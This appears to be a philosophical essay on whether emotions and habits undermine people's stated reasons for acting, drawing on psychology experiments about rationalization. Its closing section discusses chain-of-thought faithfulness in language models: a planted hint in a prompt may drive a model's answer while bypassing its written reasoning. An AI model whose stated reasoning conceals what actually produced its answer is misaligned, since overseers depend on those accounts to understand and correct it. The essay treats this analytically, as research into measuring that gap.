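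Scarantino and Nielsen themselves treat an emotion as a tendency to pursue a certain goal, which takes priority over whatever else the person is doing. The goal of fear is to avoid something, that of hatred is to hurt someone, and that of love is to be close to someone. People can normally still consider whether the goal is achievable and acceptable, and how to pursue it, although less so when the emotion is strong.

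Some of Hursthouse's examples are then direct ways of reaching the emotion's goal. Rumpling someone's hair is a way of being close to her. Covering one's face is a way of hiding, and a person may do it even in the dark because the urge to hide persists when hiding is useless. In the other examples, something blocks the goal and the person does something else instead. Scarantino and Nielsen compare this with what ethologists call displacement. A male stickleback that meets another male at the border of their territories is inclined both to attack and to flee, and it starts digging. Similarly, Jane wants to hurt Joan but thinks it wrong, so she attacks an object that stands for Joan. The man whose boss upset him cannot reach the boss, so he kicks a door, though the door does not stand for anyone.

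This account covers both the photograph and the door, which Goldie has to explain separately. But it explains less about the door than it first appears to, because ethologists disagree about what causes displacement, as Scarantino and Nielsen acknowledge. Some think surplus motivation spills over into other behaviour, some that two conflicting motives suppress each other and release a third motive, and some that the animal is anxious. Until that dispute is settled, the comparison with the stickleback mostly classifies kicking the door as displacement and does little to explain why it happens.

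Yip also suspects that the process by which people consider and pursue an emotion's goal is just reasoning with beliefs and desires. Suppose a burly thief has taken your money, and you are both angry and afraid. You can't both punch him and back away, and you need to see that punching him would put you in more danger. Something has to compare the two inclinations, and beliefs and desires are well suited to that.

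This makes it likely that Jane's beliefs guide her action, even if her hatred started it. She has to recognise Joan in the picture and know what scissors do to paper. It is much less clear that she has any belief that would give the damage a purpose. Scarantino and Nielsen dislike the word "arational" because they count venting, or pursuing an emotion's goal, as a kind of reason. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how little can count as a reason.

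### What arational actions mean for an exclusion clause

If Hursthouse is right, Jane does not believe that her action serves some end, so she does not meet the second condition of the instrumentalist account. The account then already implies that she does not act for a reason, and it needs no extra clause to exclude her case. Her case would show that some intentional actions have no reason explanation, which contradicts only the more ambitious theory that every intentional action is done for a reason.

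Jane was moved by emotion and had no reason for what she did, but people moved by emotion can also act for a reason, as Hursthouse's example of a man who runs from a bull shows. He acts intentionally, and he may well not have run if he had not been afraid, so he can meet Hursthouse's first and third conditions. She still counts him as acting for a reason, because he believes that running will keep him safe. Jane is also in the grip of an emotion, but she has no such belief.

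The same emotion can lead to actions with and without a further purpose. A father might ruffle his son's hair one day for no purpose, and the next day to reassure him before an exam. He acts out of love both times, but his love does not make it any less true that he wanted to reassure his son the second time. Similarly, Jane might gouge out the eyes in a photograph of Joan and leave it on Joan's desk to frighten her. A strict exclusion clause would imply that frightening Joan was not Jane's reason, because hatred contributed to what she did, so Jane could cite her hatred as proof that she was not trying to frighten Joan.

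The clause does no better if Smith or Yip is right. On their view, Jane's hatred gives rise to the desire that forms part of her reason, so a clause that disqualified reasons whenever an emotion contributed would disqualify her reason because the desire came from hatred.

Scarantino and Nielsen's position threatens the instrumentalist account more, because they apply it to ordinary emotional actions as well as arational ones. They hold that fear moves the man who runs from the bull without any belief and desire in between. If so, his wish to be safe and his belief about running would not cause him to run, and the account's fourth condition would fail in many everyday cases. But they also say that a person acting on an emotion normally works out how to achieve its goal and adjusts to what happens on the way. A man who heads for a gate because he thinks it is open, and turns aside when he sees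 that it is shut, is responding to his beliefs. He is also trying to get to safety, and it is hard to see how having that goal differs from wanting to be safe.

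## Emotions that sway an action done for a purpose

The man who runs from a bull is trying to reach safety, and his fear helps to explain why safety matters to him. An emotion can also affect an action whose stated purpose is unrelated to it. Suppose a manager rejects her colleague Colin's proposal to spend £40,000 on scheduling software. She says it costs too much, and she believes it. She is also furious with Colin, who contradicted her in front of her boss that morning. Someone who saw the quarrel might conclude that the cost was an excuse.

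Whether that is fair depends on what her anger did. It might have given her a new purpose, such as getting back at Colin. It might have drawn her attention to the price and away from the savings, or made her give the price more weight than usual. Or it might have made her answer before she had finished thinking. More than one of these could happen at once, but they do not affect her explanation in the same way.

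### Ends that come from an emotion

Pacherie (2002), in *Emotion and Action*, explains how an emotion can supply an action's goal. She starts from the psychologist Nico Frijda's theory that emotions make people ready for a general kind of action. Anger, for example, makes them ready to remove an obstruction, which they might do by attacking someone, insulting him or turning their back on him. Something then has to turn this readiness into a particular action, and Pacherie thinks this can happen in three ways.

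In an impulsive action, the agent does the first suitable thing available. Someone who can't get a can opener to work throws it away, which removes the obstacle but leaves the can shut. In a semi-deliberate action, the emotion sets the goal and the agent reasons only about the means. Pacherie imagines a rival who brags that he got a promotion over her by cheating and slander. She can't bring herself to slap him, so she plans her revenge without asking whether it is worth neglecting her friends and love life. In a fully deliberate action, the agent notices the emotion and decides what to do with it. Someone who dreads giving a speech may realise that she fears embarrassment, and work harder on the speech instead of inventing an excuse. Someone else may go over old wrongs until she is angry enough to confront her boss.

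The manager could be acting in any of these ways. If she wants to humiliate Colin and cites the cost because he can't easily answer that objection, her action is semi-deliberate and her explanation is false. The true reason explanation is that she rejected the proposal to get back at him, and her anger explains why she wanted to. But she may have thought for weeks that the software is too expensive and lacked the nerve to refuse a popular colleague. If she now uses her anger to bring herself to refuse, the cost is her reason.

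An emotion can also give the agent a goal that she would openly defend. If the quarrel was about Colin's overspending, it may have left the manager determined to protect the budget. She then rejects the proposal in order to save money, just as she says. Her explanation is incomplete only for someone who wants to know why she cares so much about the budget today.

### What the manager notices and how much it counts

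An example in Yip's *Emotions as Modulators of Desire* shows most clearly how emotion affects attention. A tiger escapes at a circus. Matt remembers from a documentary that he should avoid eye contact and sudden movements, but he stares at the tiger, runs wildly and forgets where the nearest exit is. His twin also wants to escape and remembers the same advice, but military training has left him unable to feel fear, and he walks out calmly. Andrea Scarantino takes such cases to show that a separate emotional system produces the frightened behaviour. Yip replies that fear gives Matt a further desire to get away from the tiger, which is stronger than his desire for safety. Strong desires draw people's attention to whatever they associate with those desires, so Matt keeps track of the tiger and doesn't think about the exit.

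If the manager's anger works in a similar way, she reads the proposal looking for faults, dwells on the price on the first page and skims the savings on the fourth. She still rejects the proposal because of the price, so her explanation is true. But it does not tell us why the savings failed to persuade her, and we need to know about her anger to understand why she rejected the proposal instead of requesting a cheaper version. The anger might also make her misread £40,000 as £400,000. She would then be acting on a false belief, as Othello did, but the cost would still be her reason. Her unbalanced reading is grounds for asking her to look again, but it would be odd to infer from it that she did not care about the price.

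Anger can also change how much the price counts once she has noticed it. Suppose she approves a proposal whenever its total score is above zero. The software's benefits add 7 and its price subtracts 6, so on a calm day the proposal would score 1 and she would approve it. The invented figures below show three ways anger could lead her to reject it. People do not add up scores like this, but the arithmetic helps to separate the cases.

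| What the anger does | Calm, full price | Angry, full price | Angry, free of charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the cost count half as much again | 1 | −2 | 7 |
| Takes 4 points off anything Colin proposes | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| Takes 10 points off anything Colin proposes | 1 | −9 | −3 |

When anger makes the cost count for more, it affects her decision only through the cost. "It costs too much" is then true, although she would not have thought so yesterday. When anger takes 4 points off, neither the cost nor the anger alone would have made her reject the proposal. Her explanation is still true, but it misleads anyone who takes her to mean that the cost was enough on its own. When anger takes 10 points off, she would have rejected the software even if it were free, so one can reasonably suspect that the cost was an excuse.

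### Deciding before she has finished thinking

Frijda's theory also covers the timing of emotional actions. Like Scarantino and Nielsen, he holds that an emotion takes priority over whatever else a person is doing. Suppose the manager has read as far as the price when Colin makes a sarcastic remark, and she immediately says no. The remark is the triggering cause of her refusal, and it explains why she answered at that moment and didn't read about the savings.

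The price may still have had something to do with her answer. If it had already inclined her to refuse, it helps to explain why she said no rather than yes, and the anger explains why she said it then. If she saw the price only after refusing, her explanation fails and is a rationalization, even if she has come to believe it. If she had noticed the price but not yet begun to weigh it, perhaps nobody, including her, could say whether it influenced her.

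Speed alone does little to show that someone acted without reasoning, because people can reason quickly. Pacherie describes someone fleeing from a bear who sees a crack between two rocks and works out that the bear is too big to follow him through it. He thinks only about the immediate danger and does not consider that he may be trapping himself, but he still has a reason for heading towards the crack.

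### Taking away the anger or the cost

These cases suggest two questions about the manager. Would she have approved the proposal at the same cost if she had been calm? And would she have approved it if she had been just as angry but it had cost nothing?

The answer to the question about being calm is yes in every row of the table. So a colleague who tells her "you would have approved this yesterday" may well be right, but he has shown only that her anger made a difference. She might also have approved the proposal if the finance director had not reminded her of the budget at breakfast, but nobody would conclude that the cost was not her reason. Anger is more likely than a reminder to distort her judgement, which may make her decision a bad one, but she can still have made it for the reason she gives.

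The question about the free software is more informative. If she would have approved it, the cost affected her decision, however angry she was. If she would have rejected it anyway, that is evidence against her explanation but not proof, because the cost and the anger may both have moved her, each being enough on its own. The woman on the stairs was in the same position, since her fear and her decision would each have taken her up.

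We also can't tell from the two questions whether her anger makes the cost count for more or takes 4 points off whatever Colin proposes. We could find out by comparing her responses to cheap and expensive proposals, since extra weight on cost would count more against the expensive ones. But the cost is an operative reason in both cases, so her explanation does not depend on which is right.

Sometimes we cannot remove the cost without also removing the anger. If the manager is angry *because* Colin wants to spend so much, a free proposal would leave her calm. The questions are easier to apply to what psychologists call incidental emotions, which come from something unrelated to the choice. Psychologists such as Jennifer Lerner have studied these emotions, typically by using something like a film clip to provoke one before participants make an unrelated decision. Everyone faces the same options,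 so if angry participants choose differently from calm ones, their anger has made a difference.

That result would not show whether the options mattered to them. To find out, the experimenters would also have to vary the options, for example by giving angry and calm managers either the £40,000 proposal or a free one. If angry managers rejected the £40,000 proposal far more often than the free one, the cost would be influencing them as a group despite their anger, though a few of them might still be rejecting everything.

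### Whether emotional behaviour has a goal

Psychologists often contrast a father who raises his voice to make his child obey with one who raises it out of anger. On a common view, the angry father's situation directly triggers the urge to shout, and thoughts about what shouting will achieve come later and refine or restrain that urge. Moors, Boddez and De Houwer, in *The power of goal-directed processes*, argue that the urge itself may depend on what the father expects shouting to achieve and how much he values that result. They think people can assess this quickly and without meaning to, especially when they have few options. Emotional actions would then differ from other actions mainly in how much is at stake.

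Moors and colleagues recommend outcome devaluation and a similar test that changes how likely the action is to produce its result. Like the question about the free software, these tests don't change the provocation. They cite a 2001 study by Parkinson in which drivers' aggressive honking depended on what the drivers expected it to communicate. They also criticise experiments that measure aggression by how much hot sauce or noise participants inflict on an opponent. These experiments often offer no other way to respond, so a participant who wants to repair his self-esteem may resort to aggression.

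The evidence does not yet establish their view, which is hard to refute for the same reason as the similar claim about habits. They acknowledge that researchers still need to show that goals shape the first urge and do not just modify it afterwards. In the published abstract of *The Power of Goal-Directed Processes*, they suggest only that such processes "could be the primary determinant of emotional behavior". In *Kinds of Goal-Directed Processes and Kinds of Values* (2026), Moors now claims that emotional and other purposeful behaviour are both predominantly goal-directed, and concludes that their mechanisms do not differ in any solid way. The honking study provides far too little evidence to support that conclusion.

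Pacherie agrees that even an impulsive action aims at an immediate result, but she thinks the agent does not represent the result separately from the means. The bear looks like something to run from, and the frightened person need not have a separate belief that running will bring safety. If she is right, the instrumentalist account fits impulsive actions poorly. It fits them better on the view of Moors and colleagues, because a goal-directed process links an action to a result that the agent expects and values. Unless the manager refuses the moment she sees Colin, this disagreement matters less in her case, because someone who reads a proposal and objects to its price can tell her end from her means.

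Even if Moors and colleagues are entirely right, their view gives the manager little help, because they say that the goals behind emotional behaviour are often hidden, sometimes from the agent herself. If she would withdraw her objection as soon as Colin apologised, then saving money is not the goal of her refusal, though it probably has some other goal.

### Huckleberry Finn and reasons the agent does not endorse

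The manager's anger, which has so far looked like interference, might also be a response to something real. Perhaps Colin has understated his costs before, and something evasive in his manner annoys her before she can say what is wrong. Jones (2003), in *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, holds that emotions sometimes alert us to important reasons we cannot put into words, even when we have judged that there are no such reasons.

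An emotion can also be useful by luck. Pacherie follows Patricia Greenspan in distinguishing whether an emotion fits the situation from whether it leads to an action that serves the agent's ends. Someone prejudiced against men in dotted ties may distrust one who happens to be a crook. The suspicion is protective, but it is not a response to any evidence of dishonesty. Similarly, the manager's anger at being contradicted might save her from buying bad software, even though it is not a response to anything wrong with the software.

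The best-known example of an emotion that is sensitive to a reason comes from Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery, but he has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he meets two slave hunters, he finds he can't do it and tells them that the man on his raft is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

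Jonathan Bennett (not the Bennett who carried his grandfather's coffin) sees this as a conflict between Huck's morality and his sympathy, which Bennett considers only a feeling. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks Huck deserves more credit on one reading. On that reading, he comes to perceive Jim as a person like himself during their time together, although he never reflects on it. If that is why he is reluctant to betray Jim, he acts for a moral reason while sincerely believing he is doing wrong. Arpaly compares him to a student who preaches selfishness with a copy of Ayn Rand in his hand but loses sleep helping his classmates.

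Huck can think that protecting Jim is wrong on the whole and still act for a reason as he sees it, because he can also see something in favour of protecting him. He wants to keep his friend safe and believes that the lie will do so. The instrumentalist account requires only that this desire and belief make the lie appealing to him, not that he approves of it all things considered. In *Emotionally guiding our actions*, Carman (2017) similarly argues that people who act emotionally care about something, and that this allows them to be aware of an emotional consideration as a reason for what they do.

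This defence shows that Huck can act for the sake of his friend. Arpaly makes the stronger claim that he is moved by a *moral* reason, though he doesn't recognise it as one. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, discusses an objection by Zoë Johnson King, who holds that if people have no idea they are doing something, they do it only by accident. On this view, if Huck has no idea that he is acting rightly, he does so by accident and deserves no credit for it. Holton answers with the example of cyclists, who begin a turn by briefly steering the opposite way. Most have no idea they do this, but they have learned to do it and do it reliably, so it is not an accident.

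Holton nevertheless doubts that Huck resembles the cyclists. They steer too fast to notice what they are doing, whereas Huck notices that he is protecting Jim and knows that the two of them trust each other, which gives him grounds to think there is something good about protecting him. In a version that Twain prepared for public readings, Huck says he can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Holton concludes that Huck is unsure about his reason rather than unaware of it. This seems the better reading of Twain, and it makes Huck a weaker example of someone moved by a reason he cannot see. Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on what Twain meant, and her example of the student does not rely on the novel.

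The question about taking away the reason also applies to Huck. Holton notes that if moral reasons move Huck, he would have acted differently had those reasons been different. On Bennett's reading, Huck is too soft-hearted to see a man in chains, so he should find it easier to betray Jim if he does not have to watch, whereas Arpaly's reading implies that he would still be reluctant. Later in the novel he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, but tears it up. That favours Arpaly a little, though Huck could also have torn it up because he imagined what would happen to Jim.

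Some philosophers would still exclude Huck, because they hold that an emotion gives someone a reason only if he acknowledges the reason before he acts, and acts because he has acknowledged it. Pacherie suspects that this requirement reflects too narrow an idea of rationality. The requirement would also mean that the woman who puts the kettle on while thinking about a meeting is not doing it to make tea. In Huck's case, it would leave us with his own explanation, that he lacked the courage to do what was right.

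## Whether the reasons people state are the ones they acted on

Huck may be wrong about why he lied to the slave hunters, even though he is as well placed as anyone to say. A habit or an emotion can make an agent's explanation false, if it moved her and the reason she gives did not. It can also make her report unreliable, if she would have given the same reason whatever had moved her. But an unreliable report can be true, so evidence that people are bad at reporting their reasons is not by itself evidence that their explanations are false.

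The woman on the stairs would sincerely say "for the exercise" even if only fear moved her, so her colleague can't tell from her answer why she climbs. If she does climb for the exercise, her answer is true but still poor evidence of why she climbs.

Suppose that 100 people in the building take the stairs. A wish for exercise moves 60 of them, and the other 40 climb only from habit or fear. When someone asks why they climb, 57 of the 60 say it is for the exercise, and so do 36 of the 40. The answer is therefore true of 57 of the 93 people who give it, or 61 per cent. But exercise moves 60 per cent of all the climbers, so although most of these answers are true, we learn almost nothing from them about who is climbing for the exercise.

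Habits are especially likely to have this effect, because someone who turns towards the stairs without thinking has no recent deliberation to remember. She may recall a decision she made years ago, or just know the benefits of taking them. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests that people may notice the planning behind their actions more often than the habits, since planning often takes conscious attention. It leaves open whether people attribute their actions to habit too rarely.

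### Stockings and faces

The best-known attack on people's knowledge of their own reasons is "Telling more than we can know", a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. According to Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), they claimed that people are often unaware of what causes their behaviour and explain it by applying common beliefs about what makes people act. On this view, even someone who names the right cause has usually inferred it rather than observed it in herself. That contradicts Davidson's remark that people usually know their reasons without evidence.

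Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, describes the most discussed experiment on this question, by Wilson and Nisbett (1978). They asked 52 shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the right, but gave other reasons for their choice. A tendency that strong would occur less than one time in 40 if position made no difference.

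Stafford objects that failing to report a cause does not show that one has no access to it. The shoppers did not know that the experimenters would analyse their choices by position. Each made one choice from one row, whereas the effect of position appears only when someone compares many choices. He adds that when a psychologist asks an impossible question, such as which of several identical pairs is best, it may be quite rational to give an implausible answer and defend it.

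The shoppers might even have acted on the reasons they gave. Suppose a shopper looks along the row and the last pair seems to her to have the finest weave. She takes it because she wants fine stockings and believes these are the finest. Her belief is false, and the position of the stockings may have caused it, but she acted on it, as the angry manager would act on a misread price. Alternatively, position might have led her to pick the pair, and she thought of the weave only when the experimenter asked. Her explanation is true only in the first case, and the shoppers' choices and answers do not show which case occurred.

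Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) made the second possibility much easier to detect. They showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why she had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and explained their preference for a face they had turned down, sometimes by pointing to features that the face they had chosen did not have. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. Cushman notes that the explanations can be elaborate.

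If someone says she chose a face for its earrings, but the face she actually chose had none, the earrings cannot have been her reason. In this respect the result is stronger than the one with the stockings. But the experimenters had misled her about which face she chose, and she had no reason to suspect a trick. She may have understood the question as asking what was attractive about the face in front of her. The woman who climbs the stairs has not been deceived about what she is doing, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary explanations are false. It does show that people can construct a false explanation without noticing anything wrong, so a person's sincerity and fluent detail are weak evidence that her explanation is right.

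Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people infer their reasons, those inferences can be reliable. The woman knows that she dreads lifts, swims on Thursdays and once resolved to get fitter. Her colleague may know none of this. He could match her accuracy only if she ignored what she knows about herself and gave the reason anyone would give for taking the stairs.

### Coffee and tiredness

Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, compared 112 American college students' explanations of why they drank coffee with a record of what they did. USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit* reports that the students rated tiredness as about twice as important as habit. Mazar and Wood then tracked the students' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week, and found that habit was just as strong an influence as tiredness.

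When someone says she had a coffee because she was tired, she usually means that she wanted to feel more awake and thought coffee would help. The study does not show that such explanations are false. In a summary for CNN (2022), Mazar and Wood say that participants were somewhat more likely to drink coffee when they were tired. The participants misjudged how much tiredness mattered compared with habit, but someone who gives tiredness as her reason for one cup is not comparing the two.

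The comparison is also not fully definite. When two causes interact, as in the invented figures for the staircase, there may be no single answer to how much each contributed. The students may have been judging which cause made better sense of drinking coffee, while the researchers measured which one predicted it. And if habits can serve goals, as *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* argues, some of the coffee drinking that the researchers attributed to habit may have had a purpose.

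But the students' explanations could also be worse than the figures suggest. A student who has had a coffee every time she felt sleepy in a lecture may now go to the machine out of habit as soon as she yawns, without thinking about becoming more alert. The record would show that she drinks more coffee when she is tired, whether she drinks it out of habit or to wake up. To tell the difference, researchers would have to change what she expects the coffee to do, for example by telling her that the machine has switched to decaffeinated.

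A second study, with 809 adults online, varied the possible causes instead of only recording them. Participants recalled a happy, unhappy or neutral memory, then repeatedly pressed a left-hand or right-hand key. When the experimenters asked whether they would help by doing some extra trials, participants answered by pressing one of the keys. According to USC Dornsife, people who had practised the key for "no" more than the other refused more often than people who had practised both equally. Yet participants were more likely to attribute their answer to their mood than to their practice.

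This is good evidence that people can miss the influence of a habit that an experimenter has just given them. It is weaker evidence about their reasons, because neither a bad mood nor a habit of pressing a particular key is a consideration in favour of refusing. Someone who says she refused because she wanted her lunch could be right about that even if she is wrong about how her mood affected her. Others may have pressed the practised key out of habit, before they had any reason to refuse in mind.

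Mazar and Wood found that people still credited inner states more than habit when they had an incentive to be accurate, and when they were explaining other people's actions. This makes carelessness and a wish to look good unlikely explanations. The result fits Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion that people rely on a general theory of why people act, and that this theory gives too little weight to habit.

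### Why people might construct reasons

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that people can learn something when they invent reasons for their actions. He uses "rationalization" for thinking up, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational, and then often adopting them. (Davidson used the same word for explaining an action by its real reason.) Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. Those beliefs and desires did not produce the action, but instincts, social norms and habits tend to lead people to do sensible things, and the invented beliefs can capture why those things are sensible.

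An infant crawls to a ledge and pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then explains the retreat by supposing that heights are dangerous, it is wrong about why it pulled back, though heights are in fact dangerous. Cushman's example of a norm is a taboo in Fiji that stops pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood. Most of the forbidden kinds are toxic, but most mothers avoid them only because of the norm. A mother who concludes from her own behaviour that the food must be harmful can work out that she shouldn't feed it to her baby or to someone who is ill, which doesn't follow from the taboo alone.

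Nothing so far guarantees that people will construct true beliefs. A woman who recoils from a snake could explain this by supposing that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman answers that rationalization approximates a form of Bayesian inference. How much her recoil supports a belief depends on how likely she would be to recoil if she held it and how plausible it was to begin with. She would recoil if she believed that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows, but she already knows that animals can't use crossbows, so she concludes that snakes bite.

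Cushman recognises that habits are a harder case. Someone who always flips the switch on entering a room learned the habit from the same experiences that taught her what switches do, so she seems to have nothing left to discover by asking why she flips it. Cushman replies that people can forget what they learned, or never notice it, and still have the habit. They may also discover a useful goal. A tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving might explain that she was trying to win the point while her opponent was off balance, and in future she can aim for that deliberately.

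Imagine a commuter who always waits beside the kiosk on the station platform. The carriage that stops there is usually the emptiest, and she formed the habit over several months because she got a seat more often when she waited there, though she never noticed the connection. When a friend asks why she stands there, she says after a moment that it is easier to get a seat. On Cushman's view, she may have constructed this reason only when she was asked, and learned something true about the trains by doing so.

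Berthelette and Kalbach, two of Cushman's commentators, deny that the commuter has anything to construct. As Cushman presents their objection, a habit that works well is best explained by a standing belief and desire, so the relevant beliefs and desires "were there all along". On this view, the commuter wanted a seat and believed, without ever putting it into words, that she would find one by the kiosk, so her explanation is true. Cushman answers that some habits do begin as reasoned actions and become automatic through repetition, but that people also form habits by storing how well an action has turned out in a given setting. Habits formed in this second way don't depend, now or in the past, on any belief about how the action leads to its reward.

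Each description probably fits some habits. The woman on the stairs chose to climb for the exercise before she had the habit, so Berthelette and Kalbach's description fits her if she still cares about her fitness. The commuter's case depends on what she did before her friend asked. Suppose she sometimes travelled only one stop and was happy to stand. If she walked past several nearer doors to the kiosk on those days too, her wish for a seat was probably not guiding her. If she got on at the nearest door on those days, the wish probably did guide her on her other trips, and the reason she gave was not a fiction of the kind Cushman describes.

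Many of the other commentators objected that most rationalization is self-serving. The angry manager, for example, would rather be someone who guards the budget than someone who punishes a colleague for contradicting her. In his reply, Cushman accepts that people invent explanations to look better to themselves or to others, and distinguishes this from rationalization that improves their reasoning. He leaves open whether the same mental process produces both. Either way, we should trust an explanation less when it flatters the person who gives it, because she would have a motive to give it even if it were false.

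### When a constructed reason begins to move someone

After talking to her friend, the commuter may start getting on at the nearest door when she is travelling only one stop. If the railway lengthens the trains and the empty carriage stops further along the platform, she may walk further to reach it. Her wish for a seat has then become the reason she acts on, but this does not make it the reason she stood by the kiosk a month ago.

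Some experimental evidence suggests that people adopt preferences to match what they have done. After people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, they rate the chosen item higher, and Cushman reports that they also choose it more often in future. But someone who picks the toaster may have liked it slightly more all along. Sharot and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem by assigning destinations at random in a supposed choice between holidays. Participants clicked on one of two nonsense words, thinking they were choosing between subliminally presented destinations such as Greece and Thailand. Afterwards they liked the destination they thought they had chosen slightly more than before.

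Stafford puts the change at about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, roughly 1 per cent, and calculates that even a classic experiment from 1956 produced a shift of only about 11 per cent. Cushman says that some commentators, including Johansson and Hall, who discovered choice blindness, regard rationalization as rare and weak. He replies that people have little to learn from a meaningless click, so a sensible person would hardly change her mind because of it. Someone in a travel agency who feels strongly drawn to Greece, and tries to work out why, has more to learn. This is a good explanation of why the laboratory effect is small, but not evidence that the effect is larger in the travel agency.

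People may also hold themselves to a reason because they have told it to somebody. Cushman discusses Levy's suggestion that rationalizing makes people more predictable, and so easier to cooperate with. Suppose the manager refused Colin's software purely out of anger but told everyone that it cost too much. A month later she refuses a friend's equally expensive proposal. She may have come to care about the budget, in which case cost is her reason this time. Or she may only want to avoid looking inconsistent, in which case she would approve the proposal if she thought everyone had forgotten what she said about Colin's. Either way, her explanation of the first refusal is still false.

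A person can act on a constructed reason even the first time, if she constructs it before she acts. In one of Cushman's examples, someone has decided to have tea instead of cake because she has eaten enough, but habit inclines her towards the cake. She then reflects that it is Lisa's birthday and that refusing it would disappoint Lisa. If she would have taken the cake anyway, this thought is an excuse. But two of the commentators, Ellis and Schwitzgebel, point out that people sometimes won't do something until they have rationalized it. If she would have kept to tea without the thought of Lisa, then she eats the cake partly to please Lisa, even though habit led her to look for a reason.

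### What would confirm a stated reason

A sincere answer to "why did you do that?" is fairly good evidence that the speaker thinks the reason she gives counts in favour of what she did. It is also some evidence of what she will do next, particularly if she now holds herself to that reason. How well it shows that the reason moved her depends on whether she would have answered differently if something else had. That is more likely when she thought the matter over recently, and when her reason is not the first one a stranger would guess. If a woman says she takes the stairs because the third-floor landing has the only window with a view of the river, she is probably not just repeating a common reason for taking the stairs.

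Changing a person's reason and watching what she does gives better evidence. Suppose the 93 people who say they climb for the exercise learn that four flights a day make no difference to their fitness. If 70 per cent of those whom exercise moves switch to the lift within a month, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, about 40 people from the first group and 4 from the second would switch. Exercise would therefore have been moving roughly nine in ten of those who switched. People's answers alone raised the estimated share moved by exercise only from 60 to 61 per cent.

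However, asking people for their reasons beforehand can spoil this test. Someone who has climbed from habit for years, but has just told a colleague that she does it for the exercise, may feel foolish if she keeps climbing after the news. If 40 per cent of the second group switched for this kind of reason, exercise would have motivated only about 73 per cent of those who switched. People's behaviour before anyone asked is therefore better evidence. If the woman was already climbing two extra floors on days when she had missed her swim, she was not doing it to be consistent with her answer.

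The manager refused Colin's proposal only once, and nobody can repeat the decision under different conditions. If she had complained about the price in an email the week before the quarrel, that would show that she already had the reason she now gives, but not that she acted on it. Her other decisions would be better evidence. If she approved someone else's equally expensive proposal that same afternoon, and expected no more from it than from Colin's, it is hard to believe that she turned his down because of the cost.

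## When an AI system's behaviour follows from its stated reasoning

Nobody can rerun the manager's decision with the price removed and her anger unchanged, but researchers can do something very similar with a language model, a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They can ask it the same question a hundred times, change one sentence and count how often the answer changes. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, so researchers can read a stated reason and then test whether it affected the answer.

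### From the prompt to the answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how a model works out how likely each possible next token is, adds one to the text, and repeats this with the longer text. The text it starts from, such as a user's question, is the prompt. A model may write stated reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before its answer. Its input then contains both the prompt and the reasoning when it writes the answer, and it can draw on either. A sentence in the prompt can therefore affect the answer by changing the reasoning, or directly, even if the reasoning stays the same word for word.

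Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, write this as a product of two probabilities, where the bar means "given":

p(reasoning, answer | prompt) = p(reasoning | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, reasoning)

The direct route exists because the prompt appears in the second factor as well as the first.

Suppose someone asks a model which of four metals would make the best railing for a seaside balcony, and adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is aluminium. Researchers often plant such hints so that they know one thing that may have influenced the answer. The model writes a paragraph about salt air and corrosion, and answers "aluminium". The hint may have led the model to write about corrosion, and its answer may depend on what it wrote. Or the hint may have been enough to produce "aluminium" whatever the paragraph contained, in which case the hint bypassed the reasoning, as the woman's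 fear of lifts might bypass her wish for exercise.

### Definitions of faithfulness

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, but they make this precise in different ways. Wang and colleagues define a process as faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the reasoning:

p(answer | prompt, reasoning) = p(answer | reasoning)

In effect, this standard counts reasoning as unfaithful if the prompt has any direct influence on the answer, however much the reasoning contributed. By the same standard, someone who works out a length on paper and glances back at the question to see whether it asked for metres or feet would not be answering on the basis of her working. In practice, Wang and colleagues allow some direct influence of this kind. Their method stops the model from drawing directly on the question as it writes the answer, but in multiple-choice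 tests it leaves the answer options visible so that the model can match its reasoning to one of them.

Wang and colleagues' definition is also more permissive than the formula suggests. As a model processes each token of its reasoning, it forms internal states that can hold information from the prompt, even if the words do not express it. They count anything that reaches the answer through these states as having passed through the reasoning. A hint could therefore affect the answer by a permitted route without changing the text, and a reader would see no sign of it.

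*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) separates three properties of a model's reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once we have the reasoning, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. Reasoning can have one of these properties without another. For example, a model might have memorised the answer to a sum and still write out a correct derivation. The derivation is sufficient, because anyone could get the answer from it, but it is not necessary, because the model would have given the same answer without it.

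Two of these properties resemble conditions of the instrumentalist account. Necessity is close to the requirement that the reason cause the action, and sufficiency is similar to, but stricter than, the requirement that the reason make the action reasonable in the agent's eyes. Completeness has no counterpart among the five conditions. It is equivalent to Wang and colleagues' formula, since the prompt adds no information about the answer exactly when the two sides of that formula are equal. Jia and colleagues hold that faithful reasoning needs all three properties, so they too include an exclusion clause. They soften it by measuring each property by degree, for example by comparing the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt with its sensitivity to small changes in the reasoning.

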